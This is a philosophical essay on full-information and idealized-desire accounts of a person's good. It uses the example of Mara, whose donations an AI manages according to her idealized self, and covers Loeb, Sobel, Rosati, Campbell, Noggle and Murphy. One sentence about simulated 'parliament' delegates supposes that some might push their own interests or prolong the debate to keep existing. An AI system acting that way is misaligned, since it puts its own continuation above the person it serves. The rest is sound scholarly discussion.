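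If Sarch is right, Rosati's argument loses its first premise. But this doesn't help full-information theorists much, because if a person's good needn't be able to engage her, these theorists lose their reason for defining it by her wants.

Hawkins's constraint also gives Mara less protection than it may seem to. The victim of the brick operation responds positively to bricks. Hawkins isn't committed to saying that bricks are then good for him, since her condition is only a necessary one. But a person could meet that condition by being replaced, and replacement was what worried Mara.

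### Loeb's dilemma

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with changes of desire that plainly look like progress. In his examples, he wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused, and he is less tempted to give up philosophy to become a lifeguard once he learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Such cases support the intuition about knowledge that full-information accounts are meant to respect, but Loeb argues that no single account can satisfy both this intuition and the one about motivation.

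Brandt's version keeps the link to motivation. As Velleman explains, the patient works only with the accepted science of the day and public evidence, and is recognisably the same person afterwards. Loeb objects that the informed desires are then too close to the uninformed ones. Someone living when every doctor recommended bleeding could have gone through Brandt's whole procedure and still wanted to be bled. We have little reason to treat being bled as good for him just because his desire for it survived.

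Railton's version avoids this, since A+ would know that bleeding does no good. But A+ is so unlike A that what A+ wants A to want may not motivate A. So Loeb thinks Brandt's theory fails to satisfy the intuition about knowledge, and Railton's fails to satisfy the intuition about motivation.

A theorist might compromise by giving the advisor more information than Brandt allows and less than Railton does. That approach depends on the link between advisor and person always weakening as knowledge grows, and it doesn't seem to. Learning about the treasurer changes what Mara wants a lot, but the new wish is as much hers as the old one. The same is true of Loeb's loss of interest in the hanging. The link is in danger when the information requires capacities the person doesn't have, or when it changes what she wants without giving her a reason for the new desire.

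### Knowing more and wanting something worse

Allan Gibbard describes a change of the second kind in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). A person who kept vividly in mind what other people's insides are like might become too disgusted to eat in company. Everything he has in mind is true, and he may have known it all since school. He hasn't corrected a mistake or gained a new reason to dine alone.

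Brandt's test has trouble here, because the disgust comes from exactly the kind of vivid, repeated attention to facts that he prescribes. An advice model seems to do better. The advisor may be queasy himself, but he knows that his actual self isn't and enjoys dinner with friends, so he ought to recommend it. However, he would have to set his own disgust aside to do so, and Railton concedes that he may be unable to.

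The problem gets harder if the vivid information changes what the advisor values. An honest official might refuse bribes but start accepting them if she dwelt on what the money could do for her children. Her better-informed self would want bribes for herself, and would also think the honest official foolish for refusing them and want her to take the money.

The objection can arise even when the original person knows how idealization would change her. In one thought experiment, a woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a certain novel turns many of its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If full information includes everything, her idealized self has presumably read it. After reading it, she would say it had opened her eyes to a better way of living, but now she would say it was going to brainwash her. Someone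 who thinks altruism is good whatever anyone wants can say which judgment is right. A theorist who holds that the idealized self's attitudes make things good for the woman can't settle it that way, because the question is whether the woman who has read the novel is her idealized self or just a damaged version of her.

One suggestion is to be suspicious of any influence that would have worked whatever its content. A brilliant enough orator might persuade the woman of egoism one day and of altruism the next, so his success in persuading her of egoism would be evidence of his skill but not of egoism's merits. The criterion handles this case well, and also the brain operation, if the surgeon could as easily have produced a quite different desire.

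The test doesn't rule out the novel. If its egoism were replaced with a recommendation of stamp collecting, nobody could expect the book to convert the same readers. What the novel offers persuades them, so it passes the test, and the woman is no less worried than before.

The criterion also condemns too much. People come to love their hometown and family through a process that would have made most of them love a different town or family just as much, yet few regard their love for their parents as the result of tampering. The usual reason for distrusting the orator is that his success doesn't depend on whether he is telling the truth. A theorist who believes that there is no truth about value apart from people's attitudes needs some other reason.

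Rosati's second requirement seems to give the right result for the altruist. When sober and calm, she doesn't care what she would want after reading the novel, so the wishes of the egoist she would become carry no authority for her. But a bigot who knows that six months among the people he despises would soften him can, just as soberly and calmly, refuse to care what his softened self would want. Most of us would say that the altruist is protecting her values and the bigot is avoiding something he ought to see, but the two-tier test treats them alike.

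### Galaxy Joe

The altruist at least understands what her egoist counterpart wants. An advisor with literally full information would be far less familiar than the altruist. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts about all the lives a person might lead, let alone compare them, so the advisor would need a vastly larger memory and probably new kinds of thought.

One thought experiment imagines a man named Joe who is enlarged until his brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world, which is filled with tiny mirrored machines that pass light back and forth in very intricate patterns. The patterns compute something that galaxy Joe has a name for, but the name stands for a concept that Joe's brain can't hold. Galaxy Joe tentatively says it is a little like happiness. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says he thinks the nearest short answer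 is no. Joe can create either this world or a meadow full of happy puppies. He is leaning towards the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an appalling mistake.

By stipulation, Joe would want the mirrored machines if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he would also want bricks if he had the brick operation. So he has to decide whether the process would improve him or ruin him. He can't check, and the only one who claims to know is galaxy Joe, whom the process produced.

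On a constitutive theory, if galaxy Joe really is Joe's idealized self, the machines are better for Joe by definition, and he can only wonder whether the idealization process was the right one. If galaxy Joe's verdict is only evidence of what is better for him, Joe can ask how far to trust it, as he might with any expert whose reasons he can't follow. But he would normally trust an expert because other people had checked the expert's results, and nobody can check galaxy Joe's.

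Railton's idea of reaching A+ by many small changes, each of which we understand, does not answer the objection. Even if Joe approved each step before taking it and never felt that he was jumping, the self who approved the thousandth step would be the product of the first 999, and the Joe who is looking at the puppies has approved only the first. The same problem arises on a human scale for Mara, who might agree to read one more book every week for twenty years without ever agreeing to what she had become by the end.

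The enlargement also makes it doubtful how much of the advisor comes from the original person. Suppose we enlarged a dog's mind in the same way. Few owners deciding whether to have an old dog put down would follow the advice of a godlike intelligence because that intelligence used to be the dog. If the connection counts for so little in the dog's case, a theorist has to explain why it counts for more in Joe's. One possible answer is that Joe, unlike the dog, already thinks about what he ought to want and sometimes hopes to grow wiser.

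### Cares the person already has

That answer is close to Gerald Beaulieu's reply to Rosati. Rosati objects that a full-information account identifies a person with the motives she has now. People also have ideals of the kind of person they want to be, which may conflict with their present motives, so the account can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her present motivation, so a full-information account can count them along with everything else.

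On this reply, the three premises may be true, but step 4 doesn't follow from them for someone with the right ideals. Suppose the blunt man is ashamed of his bluntness and wishes he could feel what his friends feel. His sympathetic advisor has a capacity he lacks and cares about things he doesn't yet care about, but he already wants to be like that, so the advisor does speak for him. The reply doesn't apply to a blunt man who is proud of his honesty and thinks sympathy is for cowards. How far it applies to Mara depends on what she hopes to become. She has some reason to listen to the Mara with twenty years of reading if she wants to be someone who follows the truth wherever it goes, but much less if she wants above all to be faithful.

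Beaulieu also argues that full information would change a person's motives in beneficial ways. This is meant to show that the idealized self can care about different things than the person does and still have authority for her. Whether it succeeds depends on the standard of benefit. If a change is beneficial whenever the fully informed self approves of it, the egoist's conversion was beneficial, since the egoist approves of it. If a change is beneficial only when the person's present cares favour it, the argument relies on the ideals she already has. A standard independent of both would answer the objection, but a theorist who had one could say what is good for a person without appealing to an idealized self.

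Tupa, another defender, accepts that a person's good must meet an internalist test and argues that the idealized self can meet it. Tupa too concedes premise 1 and disputes the step from there to the person's indifference. An idealized self easily meets Railton's version of the test, but it meets Rosati's only if the actual person accepts the conditions that produced it, and some people will not.

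Another reply is that people often defer to someone wiser who cares about different things. A young man interested in little besides motorbikes may ask his grandmother whether he should marry his girlfriend, and may give her answer more weight than his own feelings, even though he knows she cares about things that bore him. If caring about different things were enough to deprive an advisor of authority, he would be making a mistake, and he doesn't seem to be. So step 5 doesn't follow from premise 3 alone. Rosati can agree, because the young man does care what his grandmother thinks, and Rosati's argument is about a person who doesn't care what the advisor thinks.

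The example also suggests when deference is sensible. The young man has known his grandmother all his life and has seen how her advice turned out. He can ask her why, and he will understand at least some of the answer. He also treats her opinion as evidence. Neither of them thinks that her approval is what would make marrying the girlfriend good for him, and either might later decide that she was wrong. Mara could defer to a better-read version of herself on the same terms if she could hear that version's reasons and reject its advice. Her original instruction to the AI doesn't let her do either.

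## The objection that there is no single informed standpoint

So far Mara's example has assumed that there is one better-informed version of her, with one opinion. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because nobody could become fully informed about her possible lives and still be in a position to judge between them. Consequentialists who rank outcomes by how well people's lives go must judge how good each life is for the person living it, then combine those judgments across people. Sobel finds it odd that critics have mostly attacked the second step, because he thinks the first is at least as doubtful.

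### Learning what a life is like

Suppose the advisor has to say which of two lives would be better for Mara. In one she keeps her faith, and in the other she leaves it at twenty and becomes a marine biologist. The advisor needs to know what each life would be like for the woman living it, and could learn this either by hearing about the lives or by living them.

Sobel thinks that some experiences are revelations, which give a person information she could not get by hearing about them or in any other way. Frank Jackson's story about a scientist illustrates a similar idea. She learns all the science of colour without leaving a black-and-white room, but seems to learn something more when she first sees a ripe tomato. David Lewis thought that she gains no new fact, only the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. Lewis's view wouldn't help the ideal advisor much, because she has to be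 able to imagine each life.

L. A. Paul develops the point in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about. Having a child is often both. In her best-known example, someone can choose to become a vampire, and friends who have already done so all say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand. Paul asks how anyone could rationally weigh such an option before taking it, and suggests that people often have to decide whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. The example also shows why it is hard for the advisor to rely on converts. The vampires know their present life from the inside, but they judge both lives with a vampire's tastes.

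Tupa, who defends a desire theory against these critics, denies that the advisor needs the experience. He doesn't see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense, and thinks that an advisor with enough ordinary factual knowledge could judge a life without taking up its point of view. He must be right about many comparisons. Nobody has to spend a day being beaten to know that a day with a good book is better. But Sobel needs only some lives that can't be judged this way. Anyone can see that a computer program whose only instruction is to stop will stop, yet Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Similarly, we may compare many pairs of lives easily and still have no method for the rest. Mara's pair is probably among the rest, because each life would give her reasons for liking it that she wouldn't have in the other.

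Perhaps the advisor could live both lives one after the other and remember each, as in what Sobel calls the serial version, but her memories of earlier lives would change how she experiences later ones. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) illustrates this with an advisor whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock her only the first time, because she would remember it in every later life. The problem is more serious for Mara, because a woman who has never seriously doubted prays differently from one who remembers forty years in a laboratory. If the advisor lives the laboratory life first, she can't then live the devout life that Mara would have lived, and if she lives the devout life first, she enters the laboratory as a former believer.

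The remaining possibility is amnesia, in which the advisor forgets everything before each life begins and regains all the memories at the end. Campbell compares this to a dream that the dreamer takes for reality until she wakes and remembers both the dream and what came before it. Sobel regards the amnesia version as the best available to a full-information theorist and directs most of his criticism at it.

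### Voices, memories, madness and death

The "too many voices" objection would apply even without amnesia. A person's outlook changes with age, so idealizing Mara at twenty, forty and seventy gives three advisors who may disagree. Campbell notes that the problem can get worse if we assume people judge best at the end of their lives, with all their experience behind them, because a woman of fifty has many possible old ages and so a huge number of final selves to consult. A theorist could pick one moment, though any choice looks arbitrary, or combine the voices, which requires a way to weigh them against one another. The theorist could also claim that full information would bring them all to agree, but Muehlhauser and Williamson say this is a substantial claim that would need defending.

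A further objection is that the advisor's recollection may be distorted when the amnesia lifts. She suddenly remembers a devout life, a scientific one and thousands more, but remembering a life alongside so many others is very unlike living it. Part of what the devout Mara valued may have been that she couldn't picture herself living any other way, which is no longer true of the advisor. The advisor may therefore misjudge the devout life even though she remembers all of it.

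The process might also drive her mad. We can stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that anyone similar enough to Mara to set the standard for Mara's good might lose her mind under the strain, in which case no suitable advisor exists. Some critics object that this attributes human psychological limits to an ideal being, which is a fair objection if the advisor is just a device for processing information. But theorists wanted the advisor to be a version of Mara, and a mind that could take in ten thousand lifetimes without strain would lack at least one of her traits.

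Finally, an advisor who has known such heights may decide that her limited original would be "better off dead". Sobel worries about how she reaches this conclusion. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare her to someone imagining his own life after an accident that badly damaged his mind. He may find the prospect unbearable because of what he would have lost, even though he would be content. His judgment is a reaction to the contrast between the two lives, and Mara's good shouldn't depend on how her life compares with that of a being she has never met.

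Murphy quotes a remark of Sobel's that explains much of this: the limitations that theorists idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If that is right, removing them may take away part of a person's capacity to value, as well as giving a clearer view of what she values.

### Knowing about a craving

Yudkowsky has replied to these objections because they seem to threaten his proposal for AI. He treats the problem of too many voices as mostly practical. His original essay already proposed looking at a spread of possible outcomes, and he thinks we should consider as many voices as the hardware can model.

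On distorted recollection, Yudkowsky points out that an artificial evaluator need not forget anything or live through the lives in any order. He then questions whether the right verdict on a life is the one a person would reach by leading it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea. He wants an evaluator working on his behalf to know that the addiction would produce an overpowering craving, but not to feel the craving or count it as a reason to give him heroin. He wants it to predict each life accurately and judge it by his present values, which include a concern that his later desires, some of them new, be satisfied.

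The heroin example removes one motive for the amnesia version, but it is convincing because we already know that the craving doesn't deserve much weight. A newly acquired love of pineapple would count in the pineapple's favour. Mara's love of marine biology, if she acquired it, might be more like that, and her loss of faith might look to her like the craving. She can't easily use her present values to tell these cases apart when the question is whether those values are too narrow. Yudkowsky admits that he has mostly made the objection part of a larger problem rather than answered it. That problem is how to build an evaluator that cares about a person's future selves without taking on their impulses. He also has no good idea how an evaluator could value predicted conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

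His reply to the "better off dead" objection is more complete. He suspects that the problem comes from a known habit of human judgment. According to psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and a loss typically feels twice as strong as an equal gain, or a little more. Suppose the advisor's life scores 100 and Mara's scores 40. To the advisor, Mara's life is a loss of 60, which feels like a loss of 120 if losses count double, even though a score of 40 is decent on its own.

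Yudkowsky observes that laboratory experiments can exploit judgments of this kind to make people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Anyone who wants consistent preferences must therefore convert these judgments into judgments about outcomes. The evaluator then receives an accurate model of the original person, including her reactions. It no longer judges Mara's life from a reference point of 100, and it correctly predicts that a rise from 40 to 60 would bring her great joy, so it has a reason to recommend the rise.

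This deals with a bias caused by contrast, but not with an advisor who has no such bias and has simply come to think that Mara's pursuits are trivial. That advisor raises the earlier problem of a self whose cares are foreign to the person she advises.

A related reply is that the sensible advice to someone with a poor life is to improve it rather than end it. If the advisor could be raised to her idealized state, the same process could raise Mara. But a philosopher can stipulate an advisor without having any process to offer Mara, and a machine that can model an idealized Mara may be unable to idealize the real one. The theorist also still has to rank the lives open to Mara as she is. If Mara feared that the idealized woman would be someone else, she won't be reassured to learn that she could become that woman.

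### An advisor with no character

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the advisor would have any opinion to give. She starts from choices much like Mara's, between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life that develops the intellect and one that develops empathy. Whichever life a person chooses, they will come to value some of what it contains.

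In summarizing the argument, Norlin contrasts such choices with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. A person's tastes will be the same whichever flavor she picks. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which of her sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. A normal person must already have a certain character to fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to take on each character as required and then drop it. Rosati thinks such a chameleon-like being would have no independent personality from which to prefer one life to the other.

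The argument is narrower than Sobel's. It concerns where the advisor's preference comes from, so giving her perfect memory and sanity wouldn't answer it. If she prefers the sympathetic life because she is sympathetic herself, she hasn't fully appreciated the obtuse one. If she is equally at home in both, nothing seems to make her prefer one to the other.

Norlin objects that Rosati never shows a fully informed advisor to be impossible, only that attempts to imagine her lead to vexing problems. A novelist might also enter thoroughly into the lives of both a miser and a spendthrift and still have a view about which of them lived better. Rosati could reply that the novelist then returns to her own character and judges from there. The verdict would then depend on her character, so a miserly novelist might judge differently.

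Campbell considers an advisor who is obtuse whenever he isn't living someone else's life, so that he could live the sympathetic life perfectly and afterward fail to see its point. He expects that experiencing so many other perspectives would make the advisor less obtuse. Campbell concedes that nobody could appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same time, but replies that we compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream well enough without being able to taste both at once. This is a good reply to the claim that comparison requires simultaneous appreciation. Rosati's objection is different, because the ice cream taster's palate stays the same while the advisor's capacity for appreciation has to change.

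### The same facts in different words

Velleman argued against Brandt that even if the advisor needed only facts and no new experiences, her wants would still be unsettled, because a person can represent the same facts to herself in many ways, and the differences can affect what she wants. A surgeon can tell a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation or that one in ten die of it. Mara could learn the history of her congregation from a table of dates, a well-written novel, or recordings of old women singing. All three might be accurate, but each would probably leave her feeling differently about tithing.

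Brandt asked for facts to be represented vividly, but this doesn't determine whether the advisor should picture the drowned or the rescued. Requiring every representation doesn't help either, because the advisor would still have to consider them in some order, with some emphasis and some number of times. Loeb objects to the procedure on the last point, noting that repetition can leave people bored, bitter or indifferent.

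Velleman also argued that the question of what a person would want "if he knew everything" may have no definite answer. Like galaxy Joe, the person would first have to be altered, and many different alterations would give him that knowledge, perhaps leaving him with different wants. W. V. Quine similarly asked whether Bizet and Verdi, if they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian. There seems to be no fact about it, because either change would make them compatriots. Someone could settle the matter for Mara by specifying one alteration, but without a reason for preferring it, he would be choosing her good for her.

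Velleman's objection differs from "too many voices", which starts from the changes a person goes through anyway. His would apply even if Mara had the same outlook from twenty to seventy. It is also weaker for some questions than for others. For example, no honest presentation of the facts about petrol is likely to make the man with the bottle want to drink it.

### Scoring lives in pairs

Campbell answers several of these problems by changing the question. His advisor, whom he calls B+, lives through every life that some person B could lead from now on, with amnesia each time, as often as she likes. He asks her which life was more satisfying to live, in the ordinary sense of feeling better on the whole, rather than which life she wants for B.

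The advisor compares the lives two at a time. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and none for each it loses. If she still can't tell which of two lives is more satisfying after repeated trials, they are "roughly equal", and each gets one point. Campbell needs the points because rough equality isn't transitive. Suppose she finds X roughly equal to Y, and Y roughly equal to Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. Then X scores three points, Y two and Z one, which ranks them in that order.

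On this method it doesn't much matter who the advisor is. If B's life as a sailor was barely satisfying, that is a fact about the life, and any competent judge who lived it would report the same. Campbell suggests that a laboratory rat could nearly do the job by pressing levers. The selves who disagreed under "too many voices" should therefore agree, and how a person is idealized should no longer affect the result. Campbell also thinks it no longer matters whether the advisor has a strong character, because she only reports how things felt.

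The method achieves this by leaving out what the person cares about. Campbell accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that most people, fully informed, would not want that life. He claims only to measure how well a life goes from the inside, which he distinguishes from well-being as a whole. He also grants that the advisor isn't strictly necessary, because the satisfaction is there in the life whether or not anyone ranks it. His proposal therefore responds to the worry that nobody could compare lives as experiences, but it can't show that Mara's idealized self would have a settled preference, because it no longer considers what that self prefers.

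The scoring system would not answer the original question. It works for satisfaction because Campbell assumes that every life has a place on a single scale, but preferences between whole lives might go in circles. For example, an advisor might prefer life A to B, B to both C and D, and both C and D to A, while C and D tie. B then comes top with four points and A comes bottom with two, although the advisor prefers A to B. A theorist could rule out circles by requiring the advisor to be rational, but would still need a reason to think that a scale exists.

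### Lives that nobody can rank

Perhaps some lives simply have no ranking. On this view it is a mistake to expect that of any two lives one must be better for Mara, or else both exactly equal. If some of her informed selves would recommend the devout life and others the scientific one, that may be what it is for neither to be better. A theorist could write this into the definition:

X is better for A than Y if and only if every suitably idealized version of A would prefer X to Y.

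Disagreement among the voices then has a meaning, so "too many voices" is no longer an objection. The same rule applies to Velleman's different presentations. A preference counts if it holds under all of them, but not if it depends on the choice of words.

Philosophers including Joseph Raz have given a reason to think that such gaps are real. Suppose Mara's advisor, after full deliberation, prefers neither life. If the two lives were exactly equal, adding a slightly better house to the devout life should make the advisor prefer that life. It probably wouldn't, though the advisor would certainly prefer the devout life with the better house to the devout life without it.

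This is the same pattern as Campbell's X, Y and Z. The devout life with the better house is X, the devout life without it is Z, and the scientific life is Y, which ties with both. Campbell takes the pattern to mean that three lives are too close together on one scale for the advisor to separate them all. But the pattern would look the same if Y could not be compared with the others. One could try to tell the two explanations apart by improving the house further. If the lives were merely close, a modest improvement would lead the advisor to prefer X to Y, but if they can't be compared, even a large one might not.

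Under the unanimity rule, a single eccentric self can block any ranking, so the results depend on which selves count as suitable. If a theorist admits very few, the rule again favours some selves over others. If the theorist admits every self Mara might have become after enough true information, hardly any large question about her life may have an answer. That could still be the truth about Mara's good, and it would not change the verdicts about the petrol and the thieving treasurer. But it is less useful as an instruction to an AI, which has to do something with the donations every month whether or not the options can be ranked.

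### A parliament of one person's selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a way to decide what to do when the voices disagree. They borrow an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. Muehlhauser and Williamson instead make the delegates versions of one person. An AI simulates many Maras, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, then appoints some of them to vote on what to do and trade votes with one another.

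They claim that this avoids three of Sobel's four objections. The parliament has a procedure for combining voices, so having too many is no longer a problem. Distorted recollection and madness both came from the amnesia version, and here no delegate has to forget anything because each lives only one life. They concede that the parliament may do nothing about the "better off dead" objection. Voting helps to cancel errors when delegates make different ones, but if every delegate has risen far above Mara, they may all look down on her in the same way.

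Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most of Mara's possible lives would drive her insane, most delegates chosen at random could be insane too. The parliament also gives up what amnesia was meant to provide, since the delegates have not lived one another's lives. Like Paul's vampires, each is sure only of the life they have lived. The delegates may not be trying to help Mara. One might argue for whatever would make Mara most like that delegate, or prolong the debate to keep existing.

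Bostrom's method of allocating seats also doesn't work for Mara's delegates. Someone who is unsure about morality can give a theory sixty seats because she thinks it sixty per cent likely to be true, but an AI has no similar basis for deciding how many believing Maras to seat. If it simulates a hundred paths, and eighty of them run through universities with few religious students, the unbelievers may have a majority because of the sample. It could weight each path by how likely Mara is to take it, but that depends on things like where she lives and what she can afford, which have little to do with whether the path would improve her judgment.

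Even with the seats settled, voting may produce no stable winner. Say there are three delegates and three uses for Mara's donations. One delegate ranks the congregation first, then a hospital, then savings for the children. Another ranks the hospital first, then the children, then the congregation. The third ranks the children first, then the congregation, then the hospital. The congregation beats the hospital, the hospital beats the children, and the children beat the congregation, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any result. Trading could produce a compromise, such as a three-way split, but how good a bargain each delegate gets depends on what happens if they fail to agree, and the designer decides that. Some choices also can't be split well, since half a life in a convent and half a life at sea might suit none of the delegates.

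These are the problems economists and political theorists face when they combine the interests of different people. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard for the view that comparing well-being is as much a problem within one life as between lives, and the parliament seems to support this view. Sobel had complained that critics worried about combining lives but took the judging of each life for granted. Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament judges a single life by combining delegates' votes, so the critics' objections to combining apply there too. The parliament also faces a counterpart to Rosati's doubt, because although each delegate has a character, which the chameleon lacked, the vote may produce a compromise that no version of Mara would have chosen.

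Outvoting a simulated Mara differs from outvoting a member of a society, who bears a real loss and may have a complaint about fairness. The simulated Maras have no claim on Mara's savings, though Muehlhauser and Williamson worry that simulations detailed enough to be accurate might be beings with moral claims of their own. A rough method of combining the simulated Maras' votes is therefore easier to accept, since the only question is whether the result serves Mara.

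Muehlhauser and Williamson offer the parliament only as evidence, and say that knowing how their own parliaments had voted would make them feel better informed about what they value. That is reasonable, and it suggests looking at more than which side won. If ninety-five of a hundred Maras would stop the donations, having reached that view by very different routes, the living Mara has some reason to reconsider. A vote of fifty-one to forty-nine gives her almost no reason to, but an AI that carries out whatever the parliament decides would stop the donations in either case.

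## The case for limited idealization

Galaxy Joe, the advisor with no character and the quarrelling delegates all arise when we improve a person a great deal. One response is to improve her only so far as she remains the judge of her own good, even if further changes would teach her more. Philosophers who favour a limit disagree about where to set it.

### What a calm person can find out

The smallest set of improvements is what Rosati calls ordinary optimal conditions. As Norlin reports them, a person in these conditions is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Mara meets them on any quiet evening. Under these conditions, she is the one who decides whether the wishes of a better-informed self matter to her. Rosati doesn't claim that whatever Mara wants on such an evening is good for her.

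Norlin points out that Rosati's argument about authority only tells against advisors who know everything. He suggests an account that she might accept:

X is good for A if and only if A would want X if A knew everything A is capable of knowing.

This restriction rules out an advisor who remembers ten thousand lives. It also rules out galaxy Joe, since Joe's brain can't hold the concept that makes the mirrored machines worth having. But it excludes less than it seems to. Mara is capable of learning ancient languages, reading the scholarship on her scriptures and spending years among people who have left the faith, so it still allows most of her twenty years. The altruist is capable of reading the novel that would make her an egoist, so it allows that too.

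We could read "capable" strictly, to cover only what Mara could learn soon and without changing much. That comes close to Rosati's available information, and it excludes too much. If the treasurer keeps convincing false books, information about the theft isn't available to Mara however calm she is, but she would want her advisor to have that sort of fact.

Norlin thinks that once someone accepts that a person's good depends on her own viewpoint, choosing between full and limited information is mostly a matter of working out the details. In Mara's case, those details determine whether the donations continue. Both readings are flawed because they measure how much she learns, but she was worried about how the learning would affect her.

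### Cats, opera and the core of the self

In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle says he thinks theorists came to idealize people so much through small steps, each of which looks reasonable. If someone wants a wrench only because she wrongly thinks it will do the job, getting it does her no good, so we ignore desires that rest on false beliefs. Cathy would love a cat, and only her false belief that she is allergic keeps her from wanting one, so we add the desires she would have without that belief. Dave is lonely, and it has never occurred to him that a cat would be good company, so we add whatever he would want if he knew more.

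But knowledge isn't always enough. A man may believe his friends that opera would enrich his life, yet have no wish to go until he has heard some. Other tastes take training. Someone may also be too shy to enjoy singing on stage, or too impatient to enjoy being a parent, though she would find either rewarding if her character were different. So the theorist has to give the advisor the right character as well as the right information.

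Noggle thinks the steps lead to trouble here because a belief is correct if it is true, but no similar standard makes a character correct. If he became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for a business degree. A theorist can't tell which change is the improvement without already knowing what makes a life go well, which is what the theory was meant to explain. The only neutral course is to have the advisor try every character the person could have, and that leads back to Rosati's chameleon.

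He blames a tempting comparison with knowledge. Beliefs that people form under ideal conditions may well be true, and because truth is the same for everyone, those conditions can harmlessly remove whatever is peculiar to the believer. But a person's good is peculiar to her, so idealizing her in the same way removes what we were asking about. He thinks we should still correct her wants, but to bring her passing wants into line with her deeper ones.

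To explain which wants are deeper, Noggle extends Quine's image of a person's beliefs as a web with a few at the centre. He adds a web of desires, with a few very general ones at its core. A motive belongs to the core if the person can't contemplate changing it without contemplating becoming someone else. Some core desires, such as those for food, love, self-esteem and achievement, are probably built into everyone. Others belong to particular people, like a commitment to honesty or to raising a family. Religious and political convictions can also be part of the core, because people interpret everything else by them. Whims and most everyday beliefs lie at the edge, where they can change without disturbing the centre.

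An imagined change preserves a person's integrity, in his sense, if and only if it preserves the concerns, attitudes and other mental states that make up her self. (He doesn't mean identity in the metaphysician's sense. A series of events might turn him into a neo-Nazi who was still, physically, the same man, but he could not identify with that man.) So corrections should stop at the core:

X is good for A if and only if A would want X after we corrected her peripheral beliefs and desires but left her core ones in place.

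Noggle claims that keeping a person's core intact also helps with Velleman's doubt that there is any fact about what a person would want if he knew everything. He thinks that guessing what a radically transformed version of a person would want is like guessing what that person would want after a lobotomy, without knowing which parts of his mind would survive. If the core stays, enough of the person is left to give a definite answer.

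In Mara's case, the news about the treasurer corrects something at the edge. Her faith is surely near the centre, so her specification couldn't include anything that would undo it. This doesn't mean she should never reconsider her faith, because Noggle separates the question of what is good for her, given who she is, from the question of what kind of person to be. Knowing a good move in draughts doesn't help a chess player, and whether to play chess at all isn't a question about chess. To answer the second question, people usually have to appeal to moral ideals, or to something like Aristotle's idea of a life worth living.

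Noggle admits that the core has no sharp boundary, so the two questions overlap. Rosati gave him the example of a man he calls Randy, who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Other people find Randy rude and dogmatic, so he is lonely and would like not to be. If friendship and the creed are both core commitments, he may have to give one up, and he will use the rest of his values to decide which. Noggle compares this to rebuilding a ship at sea. Mara could examine her faith in the same way if her love of truth is as deep as her loyalty to the congregation, but she would then partly be deciding who to be.

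### Counting only the wants people have

Some desire theorists think we don't need an improved self. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* states the simplest version of their view, that getting what we want is good in itself for us and not getting it is bad in itself for us. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends a version on which only a person's actual desires count, even those an informed self would lack. These theories avoid the questions of whether an improved self would have authority and whether her memories would drive her mad.

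Murphy then has to explain the man who drinks petrol. *Desire Fulfillment* (2004) gives the most natural explanation. People object that someone can be worse off for getting what he wants, but he is presumably worse off because he has lost other things he wanted. The man wanted the stuff in the bottle, but he also wanted gin and a working stomach, so the desires he already had explain what went wrong.

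Murphy also denies that a desire counts for less merely because a false belief caused it. *Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010) supports this with the case of a man whose brain implant will make him crave grass as soon as he learns anything new about plant biology. His present diet depends on his ignorance of botany, but this has no bearing on what he should eat now. The paper applies the same reasoning to a man who wants to harm Joe. If his desire is unconditional, it makes no difference that learning more about Joe would happen to remove it.

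The implant case is convincing, but the conclusion about Joe is harder to accept. People often stop hating someone because they get to know him, and they usually describe this as finding out they were wrong about him, not as something that happened to their brains.

The theory also has to deal with desires that a person lacks. Dave, for example, doesn't want a cat. A supporter of Murphy can say that Dave wants companionship, and that a cat would supply it. Noggle replies that wanting companionship isn't wanting a cat if Dave doesn't know that cats are companionable. Likewise, someone who asks to see Venus without knowing that it is the morning star may be annoyed when we wake her at dawn. So a theorist who counts the cat as good for Dave has gone beyond what he wants. This objection seems answerable, because the theorist need only claim that the cat would bring about something Dave does want.

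Noggle gives a harder example. A man would like a minor political career, and he could have one by converting to racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. Murphy could answer that this would frustrate many of the man's other wants, since he detests racism. But the conversion would remove those wants too, so even without an idealized self, the theorist has to decide whether the wants he has before it count against the wants he would have afterwards.

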